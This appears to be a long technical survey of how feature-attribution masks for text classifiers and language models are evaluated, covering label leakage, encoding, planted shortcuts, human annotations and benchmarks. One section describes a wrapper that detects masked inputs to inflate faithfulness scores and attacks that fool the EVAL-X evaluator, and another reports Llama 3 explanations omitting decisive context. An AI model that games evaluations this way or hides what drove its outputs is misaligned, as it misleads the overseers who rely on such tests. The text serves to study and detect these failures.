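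Their own method, SUWR, meets this condition by starting with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more features, using only the values it has already revealed, and it can't hide them again. They conjecture that no other kind of method avoids leakage when every combination of feature values is possible. For text, this means choosing the first position to reveal before seeing any of the words. SUWR also produces a new classifier that works from partial inputs, so it doesn't explain an existing one. The condition is more useful for understanding what a mask leaks than as a test that masks should pass.

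### Masks built for a known label

Many methods can leak the label without any training, because the evaluator gives them the label to explain. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the chosen label. LIME, integrated gradients and the usual Shapley values are all class-dependent.

In the mixed review "The plot was dull but the cast was superb", the probability of "negative" was 0.60 for the full text and 0.90 for "dull" alone. Suppose "superb" alone gives 0.15 for "negative" and 0.85 for "positive". A one-word mask for "negative" selects "dull", and one for "positive" selects "superb". Each mask makes its label look nearly certain, although the model was undecided about the full review.

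If the evaluator builds each mask for the true label, the masks will seem to predict labels better than the full text does. Suppose 60% of reviews like this one are negative. The average log-probability of the true label is −0.67 with the full text and 0.6·ln 0.90 + 0.4·ln 0.85, or −0.13, with these masks. The improvement comes entirely from using the true label to choose the mask.

Using the predicted label removes this advantage. Every mask is then {dull}, and the average falls to −0.98. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, a method without access to the true label cannot beat the full input on average. Such a method can still mislead in individual cases. A reader who sees only "dull" will think the review is more negative than the model did. Their example is a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" might raise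 the apparent probability of readmission from 55% to 80%.

Their alternative is to ignore individual labels and prefer masks that keep the whole set of label probabilities close to the original. They value a set of features S at

v(S) = −KL( output on the full input ‖ output on S )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compute Shapley values from v. They call this method SHAP-KL. DiffMask's limit on divergence follows the same principle, whereas MaRC's objective rewards any increase in the label's probability.

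In the mixed review, v is −0.31 for {dull}, −0.53 for {superb} and 0 for both words together, so it is correctly highest for the pair. But v is −0.02 for the empty mask, because the model's output with no words shown (0.50) is close to its output on the full review (0.60). An objective that also penalises mask size could easily select the empty mask. The Shapley values are 0.12 for "dull" and −0.10 for "superb", so a ranking would put "superb" below words that have no effect. Preserving the full output is a good criterion for judging a mask, but SHAP-KL's ranking won't always find the mask that meets it.

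Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. With the true label, many class-dependent methods did better on all three datasets with a subset of the features than with all of them. SHAP-KL and a faster version mostly did not. With the predicted label, the alternative methods were better on average for the recordings and photographs but not for the discharge summaries, where LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618, with overlapping confidence intervals.

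Class-dependent masks still suit some questions, such as which words count in favour of a given class. "Dull" is the right answer when that class is "negative", but it is a mistake to present it as the reason for a 0.60 prediction.

### EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate network trained to predict labels from randomly masked inputs. Each feature is kept with probability one half, regardless of the input. Because these masks are independent of the label, the network can't learn to infer the label from the mask itself. Remove-and-retrain doesn't prevent this, because it trains its new model on inputs masked by the explainer.

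They also built REAL-X, an explainer whose predictor learns only from random masks, and BASE-X, a jointly trained version for comparison. The results on handwritten digits were:

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's single pixels are almost useless, since guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. REAL-X has an advantage here because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X, but the size of the drop for the other methods is still informative.

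For long texts, the training masks should vary more in how many words they keep. Keeping each word with probability one half almost never leaves just a few words, as with ProxySPEX's random masks, so a ten-word explanation is out of distribution for the evaluator too. Drawing a new masking rate for each text, as in masked fine-tuning, would address this.

EVAL-X also learns from the true labels, so it tests whether the selected words predict those labels in the data. To test an explanation of a particular model, the evaluator network should learn from that model's predictions instead.

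### Measuring the extra information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by essentially the same condition as label leakage. An explanation encodes if, for some selections,

p(y | selected values, mask) ≠ p(y | selected values)

The definition covers more than arbitrary codes. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer might use "not great" to infer that the review is negative and then select "terrible", which is more common in negative reviews but here describes the day. The definition also covers the blood-test example, in which a hidden feature determines which feature the explainer selects. The shortest mask in De Cao and colleagues' question-answering example has a similar fault, because it keeps the answer but hides the question needed to identify it as the answer.

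They also distinguish two standards for evaluation methods. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, and that remove-and-retrain is neither.

Their proof uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a with probability 0.9. If c is tails, it copies b with probability 0.9. An explainer limited to one coin can select a when c is heads and b when c is tails. This explanation encodes, because the choice of coin reveals c. EVAL-X doesn't use c, so it assigns probability 0.7 to the label matching the selected coin, and the explanation's average log-probability is 0.9·ln 0.7 + 0.1·ln 0.3 = −0.44. Always selecting a doesn't encode but scores lower, at −0.61. The best score, −0.33,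 requires showing c as well. A limit on size can therefore make an encoding explanation score highest, even under EVAL-X.

The remedy that Puli and colleagues propose, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(mask; label | selected values)

In the coin example, the mutual information is 0.10 in natural-log units. With the paper's value of α = 20, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. An explanation that reveals nothing about two equally common labels scores −0.69, so in the paper any lower score counts as evidence of encoding.

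The STRIPE-X paper describes its method as a strong detector, but its theorem only guarantees that some large enough α exists for each pair of explanations, and no fixed α works for all pairs. At α = 20, an explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.33 can encode up to about 0.018 units and still score higher than an uninformative one that doesn't encode. Encoding this slight is rarely a concern in practice. Estimating the penalty is a bigger problem because it requires training another network, and any error in the estimate is multiplied by 20.

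REAL-X failed this test on an image task in which a colour determined whether the label came from the upper or lower picture. It always selected the relevant picture and never the colour. Training with randomly masked inputs did not prevent encoding when the explainer could select only one part of the image.

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations that Llama 3 wrote. Each review had the form "My day was X and the movie was Y", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and all the words it had used to determine it. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie but not the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the movie. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

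The result is easy to verify without STRIPE-X. In one review, Llama 3 selected only "hollow", but when the second sentence changed, it selected only "resplendent". The second sentence clearly affected the selection, although neither explanation included it. The reviews are artificial and come from a single template, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary text.

### A wrapper that inflates the scores

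An explainer that encodes the answer in its masks produces bad masks that score well. Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can also make any masks score well without changing them. Their method works because the sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness depend on the model's predictions for texts with missing words, which are easy to tell from ordinary texts.

Their wrapper puts a second BERT network, the case detector, in front of a classifier. The detector classifies the input as an ordinary text, the selected tokens alone, or a text without its selected tokens. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the classifier originally predicted, so a task with two labels has five cases. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the classifier unchanged. It gives the original label a probability of 1 if the detector detects the selected tokens alone, and 0 if it detects a text without them.

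Suppose a faulty method selects {plot} in the running example. On the original classifier, this mask has a sufficiency gap of 0.45 and a comprehensiveness of 0. With a wrapper trained on this method's masks, f({plot}) becomes 1 and the output without "plot" becomes 0. The sufficiency gap falls to −0.05 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.95, so {plot} now scores better than {dull, boring} does on the original classifier.

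Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each attribution method and used the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. On film reviews, they got these results:

| Method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency gap before | Sufficiency gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
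| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and its predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews were essentially unchanged. With the wrapper, random tokens scored better on comprehensiveness than every real method did without it. The sufficiency gap changed less because it was already small.

Some of the published figures may be unreliable. The results for random tokens are identical on film reviews and BoolQ, both before and after wrapping, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The text also reports 100% confidence on the selected tokens after wrapping, which contradicts the positive gaps for attention and integrated gradients. The increases for the three real methods are too large for these problems to affect the conclusion.

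They attacked EVAL-X differently, by choosing the explanations themselves. The first attack uses the classifier only to get its predicted label, then selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label, based on how often they occur under each label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, almost equal to the classifier's own 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X did not detect these explanations.

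The second attack searches for tokens that make the evaluator predict the desired label. With access to EVAL-X, the attack needs only one token to match the classifier's accuracy. Without access, it uses four trained imitations of EVAL-X and selects tokens by majority vote. The real EVAL-X is then right 80.0% of the time with ten tokens and 91.0% with 100.

These attacks expose different weaknesses. The first mostly selects words like "dull" in negative reviews, which are evidence about sentiment. EVAL-X correctly gives them a high score, but that score doesn't show that the classifier used them. The second exploits mistakes in the evaluator, so the tokens it selects need not be evidence of anything.

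### Models that nobody has tampered with

An ordinary classifier has no case detector, so the wrapper experiment doesn't imply that its scores are inflated. But the experiment does show that we can infer little from the scores about how a model processes ordinary texts. Two models can make the same predictions for the same reasons on every real review and still differ by 0.71 in comprehensiveness. Accidental differences in how models without a wrapper process fragments can have a similar, though presumably smaller, effect. This is another reason not to use these scores to compare models.

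Comparing masks on one untampered model is safer because the way the model handles fragments affects every method, although some methods may still produce fragments that the model processes unusually. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model to improve these scores or selects the best-scoring model from many candidates. Either procedure can reward special behaviour on masked text, even if nobody intended it.

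Hsia and colleagues note that training on masked text would bring masked inputs into distribution, but they doubt that this resolves the underlying problem. Fine-tuning on masked text with the correct labels does help when a model has not been manipulated to inflate its scores, because it penalises outputs that have no basis in the remaining words. An evaluator who can retrain a suspect model could also use this method to remove a wrapper's score-inflating behaviour, but would then be evaluating a different model.

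But a model that has seen masked text may still process it differently from ordinary text. The case detector learned to recognise masked inputs by training on them. So if a model's supplier controls the training, a claim that the model has seen masked text doesn't protect against a wrapper. Masked training also doesn't prevent an explainer from choosing its words according to the label.

### Checks for encoding

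The simplest check is to predict the label from the mask's positions alone. The evaluator replaces each text with its mask, a list of 0s and 1s, then trains a small classifier on some of these lists and tests it on the rest. A classifier that receives only the text's length provides the baseline. If the positions predict the label much better than the length does, the evaluator should test whether they also improve a prediction made from the selected words. They should add little if they predict the label only because negative reviews have their verdicts at the end, but they will add a lot if the explainer uses a positional code. This check can miss a code that uses the full stop and comma. Detecting that code requires a model that receives the tokens.

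The evaluator can check whether a mask depends on the label by building one for each possible label and reporting the model's output on each, next to f(N). For the mixed review, this gives 0.90 for "negative" with {dull}, 0.85 for "positive" with {superb}, and 0.60 for "negative" with the full text. A reader who sees all three won't mistake either word for the whole explanation. If a method can produce an equally convincing mask for a label to which the model gives a very low probability, its masks are weak evidence for the predicted label too.

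An evaluator can test for omitted context by changing the hidden words, as in the Llama 3 example. If a small change outside the mask makes the method select different words, the original mask left out something that affected the selection. The selection will always depend somewhat on the hidden words, so the evaluator should look for ones that repeatedly alter it when changed, such as "never" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives.

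Finally, the evaluator should score the masks with a model that the explainer wasn't trained against. A second copy of EVAL-X with a different random seed isn't enough, because tokens selected with Hsia and colleagues' imitations also worked on the original. A model with a different architecture, trained on different reviews, should share fewer of EVAL-X's mistakes. Scoring with such a model can reveal that the selected tokens carry no evidence, but the evaluator has to test the original model to find out whether it used them. To look for a wrapper, the evaluator can repeat the faithfulness test on the original model with several removal methods. If the wrapper's detector was trained on texts with deleted words, it may not recognise fluent substitutes, and the inflated scores should then drop.

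## Testing against known answers and human annotations

In a deletion test, the evaluator infers what a model relied on from its outputs on altered texts. An evaluator who already knows which tokens the model relies on can check a mask directly. De Cao and colleagues could do this for their digit-counting network because it was small enough to inspect. For a language model, the evaluator can train the model to rely on chosen tokens, or write a prompt in which only one passage contains the answer. Human annotations are also a common reference, but they record which words people find convincing, so they test whether a mask agrees with human judgment, not whether it shows what the model relied on.

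### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a simple rule that a model learns from its training data and that doesn't hold elsewhere. Classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, can learn to go by a rating such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which attribution methods would reveal such a rule by planting one themselves:

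1. They chose a rule. In the simplest one, the marker "#0" means that the label is 0 and "#1" means that it is 1. Neither marker occurs in the original data.
2. They copied some real texts, inserted markers at random positions and set the labels by the rule, whatever the texts said. This made each dataset 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data only.
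4. They tested both models on new texts that all contained markers.
5. They ranked the tokens of these texts with each attribution method and counted the markers among the top-ranked tokens.

The fourth step checks that the model learned the rule. Models trained on the mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of the marked texts, while models not trained on it were right on 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text did not predict the label, so only the markers could explain the higher accuracy. Learning the rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. The results were very similar when the rule always contradicted a text's original label.

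### Scoring two masks

Suppose a classifier has learned to call a review positive only if it contains all five of a set of markers. A 40-word review contains all five, so they are the correct explanation. One method returns a narrow mask and another a wide one:

| Mask | Tokens selected | Markers found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Wide | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

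Precision is the share of selected tokens that are markers, and recall is the share of markers that the mask selects. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The narrow mask has the higher F1, but it isn't sufficient, because the classifier no longer calls the review positive when only four markers are left. The wide mask preserves the prediction, although half of its tokens are irrelevant. Recall is therefore worth checking separately when a rule requires every marker.

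Bastings and colleagues avoid comparing masks of different sizes by selecting as many tokens as there are markers, which makes precision and recall equal. Suppose the narrow mask's method ranks the five markers 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 30th, and the wide mask's method ranks them 1st, 3rd, 5th, 8th and 10th. With five tokens selected, the narrow mask's method scores 0.8 and the wide mask's method scores 0.6. Bastings and colleagues also report how many of the top-ranked tokens it takes to include every marker. The wide mask's method does better on this measure, with 10 tokens rather than 30.

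### Markers that only work together

Bastings and colleagues also planted two rules that involve a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a special context token is also present. In the other, "#0" and "#1" both appear, and the first determines the label. To discourage the model from relying on one token alone, they added single tokens from each pair to ordinary training texts without changing the labels.

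Pairs such as "not" and "good" are a harder test because neither token has any effect alone. Suppose the output is 1 with both tokens and 0.5 otherwise. A method that adds each token by itself to an empty text gives both a score of 0. If LIME's random masks keep each token with probability one half, a single decisive marker raises the average output by 0.5. Each member of a pair raises it by only 0.25, because its partner is missing half the time. If the masks keep 10% of the tokens, the increase for each member of the pair falls to 0.05.

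Leave-one-out easily finds pairs of tokens that are both required, since removing either one causes the full 0.5 drop. It handles redundant tokens poorly, so a thorough evaluator would also plant a rule that either of two markers can trigger.

These were the precision scores on short film reviews (SST-2) for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time:

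| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding. It was nearly perfect on BERT but found about half of the paired markers on the LSTM. A score of 0.50 on a pair can mean that a method always finds one token and never the other, and a mask that keeps only one of them doesn't preserve the prediction. On a dataset of toxic comments, gradient length on the LSTM needed 26 tokens on average to include both tokens of the context rule.

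Small details of a method also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring its length, let positive and negative values cancel, and precision stayed below 0.5 on every dataset. LIME usually did better when it hid words with the unknown-word token than with BERT's mask token. These results each come from a single training run and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why evaluators should test the exact configuration they plan to use.

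The check on marked texts can't show that a model learned the context rule, because every text in that test set contains the context token. A model that ignored this token and followed only "#0" or "#1" would also be right every time. For such a model, an explanation method that ranked the context token low would be correct but lose half its score. Testing the model on texts that contain "#0" without the context token would show whether it needs both.

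### Passing an easy test

A planted rule is far simpler than most of what a model learns from natural text. The markers have no other meaning, the rule has no exceptions, and one or two tokens determine the label. Natural evidence is usually spread over many words that partly overlap and partly conflict. Defenders of the test can reply that a method that misses a single decisive token can't be trusted to find subtler evidence.

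That is a good reason to test methods this way, but passing is weak evidence that a method will work on harder cases. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single marker in long film reviews but only 35% of the tokens in the context rule.

Failing such a test isn't conclusive either, because a rule that is easy for the model may be hard for the method. Planted rules can make a model so certain that its probability barely responds to small changes in the input. With single markers in toxic comments, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.69 on BERT when it explained the logit, but about 0.28 when it explained the probability. This choice hardly matters for the ordinary gradient, because converting a logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path, and that number changes along the way. A method that fails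 because the model is so certain might do better on a review the model is undecided about. Still, whoever wants to use a method that failed has the burden of showing that it works.

### Planted facts in long prompts

With a decoder-only model, the evaluator can plant a fact in the prompt without retraining. The RULER benchmark hides arbitrary numbers in a long text and tests whether the model can retrieve them. *LoongRL* (2025) quotes one of its questions: "What is the special magic number for wandering-age mentioned in the provided text?" The model could not have learned such a number in training, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the planted sentence.

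Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, ran seven attribution methods, including their own, on tests of this kind. DeltaTrace measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response falls when end-of-text tokens replace the context, then divides this difference among the replaced tokens. Its main rival, FlashTrace, traces importance backwards from the answer through the model's written reasoning. Liang and colleagues selected each method's top 10% of tokens and measured what share of the planted sentences' tokens they included. The results for Qwen3-8B, with 100 prompts per row, were:

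| Numbers requested | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | Perturbation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.2% | 46.3% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 13.6% | 7.7% | 1.0% |

Recall falls steeply as the number of planted facts rises. It may fall partly because the planted sentences take up more of the text while the limit stays at 10% of the tokens. If eight sentences made up 20% of the tokens, even a perfect ranking could recall only half of those tokens. A random choice of 10% of the tokens would recall about 10%, so with eight facts only DeltaTrace beat chance, and only slightly. Four of the seven methods recalled about 1%, so they systematically ranked other tokens higher. Selecting as many tokens as the planted sentences contain, as Bastings and colleagues do with markers, would make the rows easier to compare.

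The deletion test ranked the methods differently on the same prompts. Liang and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. FlashTrace did better in all three rows, with 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429 for eight facts, even though DeltaTrace had found more of the planted text. This could be because recall gives every word of a planted sentence equal credit, while hiding only the number may be enough to ruin the answer. A mask of just the keys and numbers would get low recall although it missed nothing important.

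Liang and colleagues also used 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different passages. A method succeeded if it selected every annotated supporting fact while selecting no more than 30% of the text. On Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP, an older method, scored 87.5% and DeltaTrace 85.4%, a difference of one question. The questions cover ordinary facts that a model may already know, so the annotated passages are a less certain reference than planted numbers.

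When a model writes out its reasoning, its final answer may copy a number from that reasoning rather than from the prompt. An attribution method that explains only the answer can then credit the reasoning without tracing the number back to the prompt. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, methods that traced only a limited number of steps back gave most of the credit to nearby reasoning tokens and missed the parts of the image that supported the answer. DeltaTrace can avoid this by explaining the reasoning and the answer together.

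For very long prompts, finding the right passage may be more useful than finding the right tokens. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) developed TracLLM, a faster search for such passages, because they found existing methods, such as Shapley values, too inaccurate or too slow.

Any known-source test also needs a baseline that ignores the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing outputs to training data, reports that keyword search did well on earlier benchmarks because the supporting facts shared wording with the output. Tests with planted facts have the same weakness, since a keyword search can use the word "wandering-age" in a question to find the right sentence. If an attribution method can't beat that search, its score is no evidence that it reveals anything about the model.

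### Prompts with one decisive example

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of examples in which only one settles which rule applies. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first, so the right continuation of "i →" is "iii". The decisive example works only in combination with another, so they checked both whether each method ranked it first and whether it was in the top two.

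The tests used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each task, and excluded wrong answers. Erasure, which blocks attention to one example at a time, generally worked best. As on BERT, gradient length often beat more elaborate gradient methods, of which integrated gradients did worst. The gradient methods also tended to work less well on larger models, so good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

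Even erasure ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of cases in one task, where the rule was to copy either the letter at a fixed position or the letter that differed from the others. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B was right 98% of the time under the position rule and 0.5% of the time under the difference rule, so it evidently defaulted to the position rule. In the task with added or doubled letters, the model had a weaker default, and erasure succeeded in 92.2% of cases.

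If the model gives the same answer without the decisive example, a low erasure score correctly measures the effect of removing it, though Ye and colleagues treat these misses as a limitation of erasure. The model may still have used the example when it was present, which is the hindsight problem again. An evaluator could keep only the prompts whose answer changes without the example, but that would almost guarantee that erasure succeeds. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours erasure, so the design is better suited to comparing methods that don't work by removal.

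### Agreement with human annotations

To collect human rationales, researchers typically show annotators a text and its label and ask them to highlight the words that justify the label. The words they highlight depend on the instructions. For "The plot was dull and boring", an annotator asked for enough evidence to justify the label might highlight only "dull", while one asked for all the evidence would highlight both adjectives.

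Suppose the review is "The plot was dull and boring and I nearly fell asleep twice", and an annotator highlights "dull and boring" and "nearly fell asleep". A mask selects "was dull and boring" and "asleep". Three measures compare them:

- **Token F1** counts single words. Four of the mask's five words are among the annotator's six, so precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.
- **Overlap-based F1** is the span F1 from the MaRC comparison. "was dull and boring" shares three of four words with the annotator's phrase, which is more than half, so it matches. "asleep" shares one of three words and doesn't. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.
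- **Average precision** uses a full ranking. If the method ranks the words "dull", "boring", "was", "asleep", the first "and", "plot", "fell", "nearly", the annotated words are at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5, 5/7 and 6/8, which averages 0.84.

Half of the words in this review are annotated, so a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.60. The scores should be compared with such a baseline, especially when annotators highlight a lot of text.

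Agreement with human annotations is a reasonable measure if the mask is meant to help readers find relevant passages, for example when moderators check long posts. If other tests have shown the mask to be faithful, high agreement also suggests that the model relies on sensible evidence, while low agreement may indicate that it uses a shortcut. Agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. MaRC, for example, agreed best with annotators, but Shapley values did better on both faithfulness measures.

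Evaluators can check whether the masks' agreement with human annotations depends on the model at all by replacing the model's weights with random ones. If the masks still match the annotations, the match comes from the text or the method. Similar masks for different models can also come from the text or the method. *DMDIntel* presents its nearly identical top five words for one post on Llama and Qwen as a strength, but a method that mostly reflected the text would give the same result.

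*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* warns that human annotations often reflect people's prior beliefs, and uses the judgements of other language models for open-ended answers. This doesn't solve the problem, because what those models judge relevant may differ from what the explained model used.

### When agreement and deletion disagree

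*DMDIntel* (August 2026) contains a useful comparison on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and other posts. Its own method ranks tokens by how strongly they contribute to the main patterns in the model's hidden states. For the reference, GPT-4.1 ranked the words that mattered most for each label. The paper measured how many of these words each method recalled in its top ten, and how far accuracy fell after hiding the words that the method ranked highest:

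| Model | Recall: integrated gradients | Recall: DMDIntel | Accuracy drop: integrated gradients | Accuracy drop: DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 57.0% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 34.8% | 44.5% |

On Llama and Qwen, integrated gradients recalled fewer of the reference words but caused the larger drop in accuracy. According to the paper, the method focuses on a narrow set of openly toxic words and misses context that also matters. But if hiding those few words lowers accuracy more, they are probably closer to what the models relied on. For one hateful post, GPT-4.1 listed six reference words, including "refugees", "fault" and "oxygen". If a biased classifier relied only on "refugees", a faithful mask would recall just one of the six.

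The pattern is only suggestive. It doesn't hold on Mistral, and a gap of 0.04 in recall amounts to about 0.2 words per post. The reference is also uncertain. Two people ranked the words in 100 of the posts, and their rankings had a similarity of 0.62 to each other and 0.54 to GPT-4.1's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In these results, the paper's method came last of three on accuracy drop for both Llama and Qwen, which contradicts the paper's claim that it always came first or second.

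### Testing whether people can predict the model

An evaluator can test whether masks help people understand a model by asking people to predict the model's outputs. Participants see several texts with the model's outputs, and some participants also see masks. They then predict the outputs for edited versions of the texts. Another group should see random masks, because highlighting alone may make people read more carefully. The test would be poor if participants saw a mask of the text whose output they had to predict, because the choice of words can give the output away.

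The edits should remove single words as well as whole masks. A reader who sees the mask {dull} will probably expect the model's prediction for "The plot was dull and boring" to change when "dull" is removed, but the probability of "negative" only falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The mask {dull, boring} may also mislead them, because it doesn't show that either word alone is enough for the prediction. Listing {dull} and {boring} as separate sufficient masks should help readers predict the model's output more accurately, and this kind of experiment could test whether it does.

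## Comparing attribution methods on benchmarks

To choose between attribution methods, an evaluator has to run them on many texts with the same model and score them the same way. Benchmarks exist for this purpose, but published rankings often contradict each other because the comparisons use different removal methods and mask sizes, and differ in what they allow each method to optimise.

### Datasets and toolkits

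ERASER, the benchmark that introduced the sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness for text, combines seven existing datasets:

| Dataset | Task | What annotators marked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a treatment in a clinical trial raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | Passages in the trial report |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | The passage with the answer |
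| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | Phrases |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | Sentences |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer about a text is correct | Sentences |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | Words in the question |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words in both sentences |

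Annotators marked single words in some datasets and whole passages in others, so agreement scores from different datasets aren't comparable. In some datasets, annotators could stop once they had marked enough evidence for the answer, so a mask that selects another, equally good passage loses points. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting exhaustive annotations for part of the data.

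ERASER uses BERT in most of its baseline models, although BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and some ERASER documents run to thousands. A BERT classifier learns one task from one dataset, while a decoder-only model gets its task from a prompt, and its pretraining data may include ERASER's texts. The texts are still usable, but a ranking of attribution methods on BERT is weak evidence of how they rank on a chatbot.

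*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* uses five tasks from earlier work on decoder-only models: IMDb, SST-2, BoolQ, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. IMDb contains whole film reviews and SST-2 single sentences from reviews, and the study samples 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each. In TellMeWhy, the model answers "why" questions about short stories, and in WikiBio it continues a biography from its first two sentences.

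For the first three tasks, the prompt tells the model to reply with a single word, so the target output can be that word's probability. TellMeWhy and WikiBio have no fixed set of answers, so tests that count label changes can't be used on them. In WikiBio, the model may also write from information about the person that it memorized in training, rather than from the prompt.

Two open-source toolkits compute most of the standard scores. Captum works with any PyTorch model. For language models, it offers methods that hide parts of the prompt, such as leave-one-out, LIME and sampled Shapley values, and gradient methods such as integrated gradients. It can return one score per prompt token for the whole output or separate scores for each output token. Inseq builds on Captum and specialises in models that generate text. It scores all the tokens that precede each generated token, including earlier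 generated tokens, using gradients, attention weights or perturbations.

Using a toolkit doesn't make two studies comparable, because the user still chooses the target output, the replacement, and how to reduce a gradient with thousands of components to one number per token. The planted-shortcut tests showed that this last choice alone can turn one of the best methods into one of the worst.

### Search against random search

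Hase and colleagues compared established methods with random search, which draws many masks of the required size, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the best score. They used 500 test texts from each of six datasets: SNLI, SST-2 and four from ERASER. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT classifiers with different random seeds. They typically allowed each method 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. When a document came with a question or a claim, they hid words only in the document.

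They also introduced parallel local search. It starts ten searches from random masks. At each step, a search tries a mask close to its current one that it hasn't tried before, and moves there only if the score improves. The results below are for BERT with ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over masks that select 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens:

| Method | SNLI: gap | SNLI: compr. | BoolQ: gap | BoolQ: compr. | Evidence Inference: gap | Evidence Inference: compr. |
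|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 26.5 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 52.0 | −16.1 | 47.6 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 87.4 | −0.6 | 55.8 | −17.1 | 42.8 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 88.0 | −1.2 | 72.8 | −20.8 | 56.3 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It led the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness (on BoolQ) and up to 5.4 points on the sufficiency gap (on Evidence Inference, with classifiers also trained on masked text). LIME, the best of the methods that rank tokens, lost to random search on the sufficiency gap in nine of ten comparisons but beat it on comprehensiveness in seven of ten.

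Random search does well on short texts because there are few masks to try. The review "The plot was dull and boring" has only 15 pairs of words, so 30 random draws have an 87% chance of finding {dull, boring}. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs, and 1,000 draws have only a 5% chance of finding one particular pair. Long texts usually have many good masks, so the odds are better in practice. Even so, parallel local search beat random search by 17 points of comprehensiveness on BoolQ's passages, compared with 0.6 on SNLI's short sentences.

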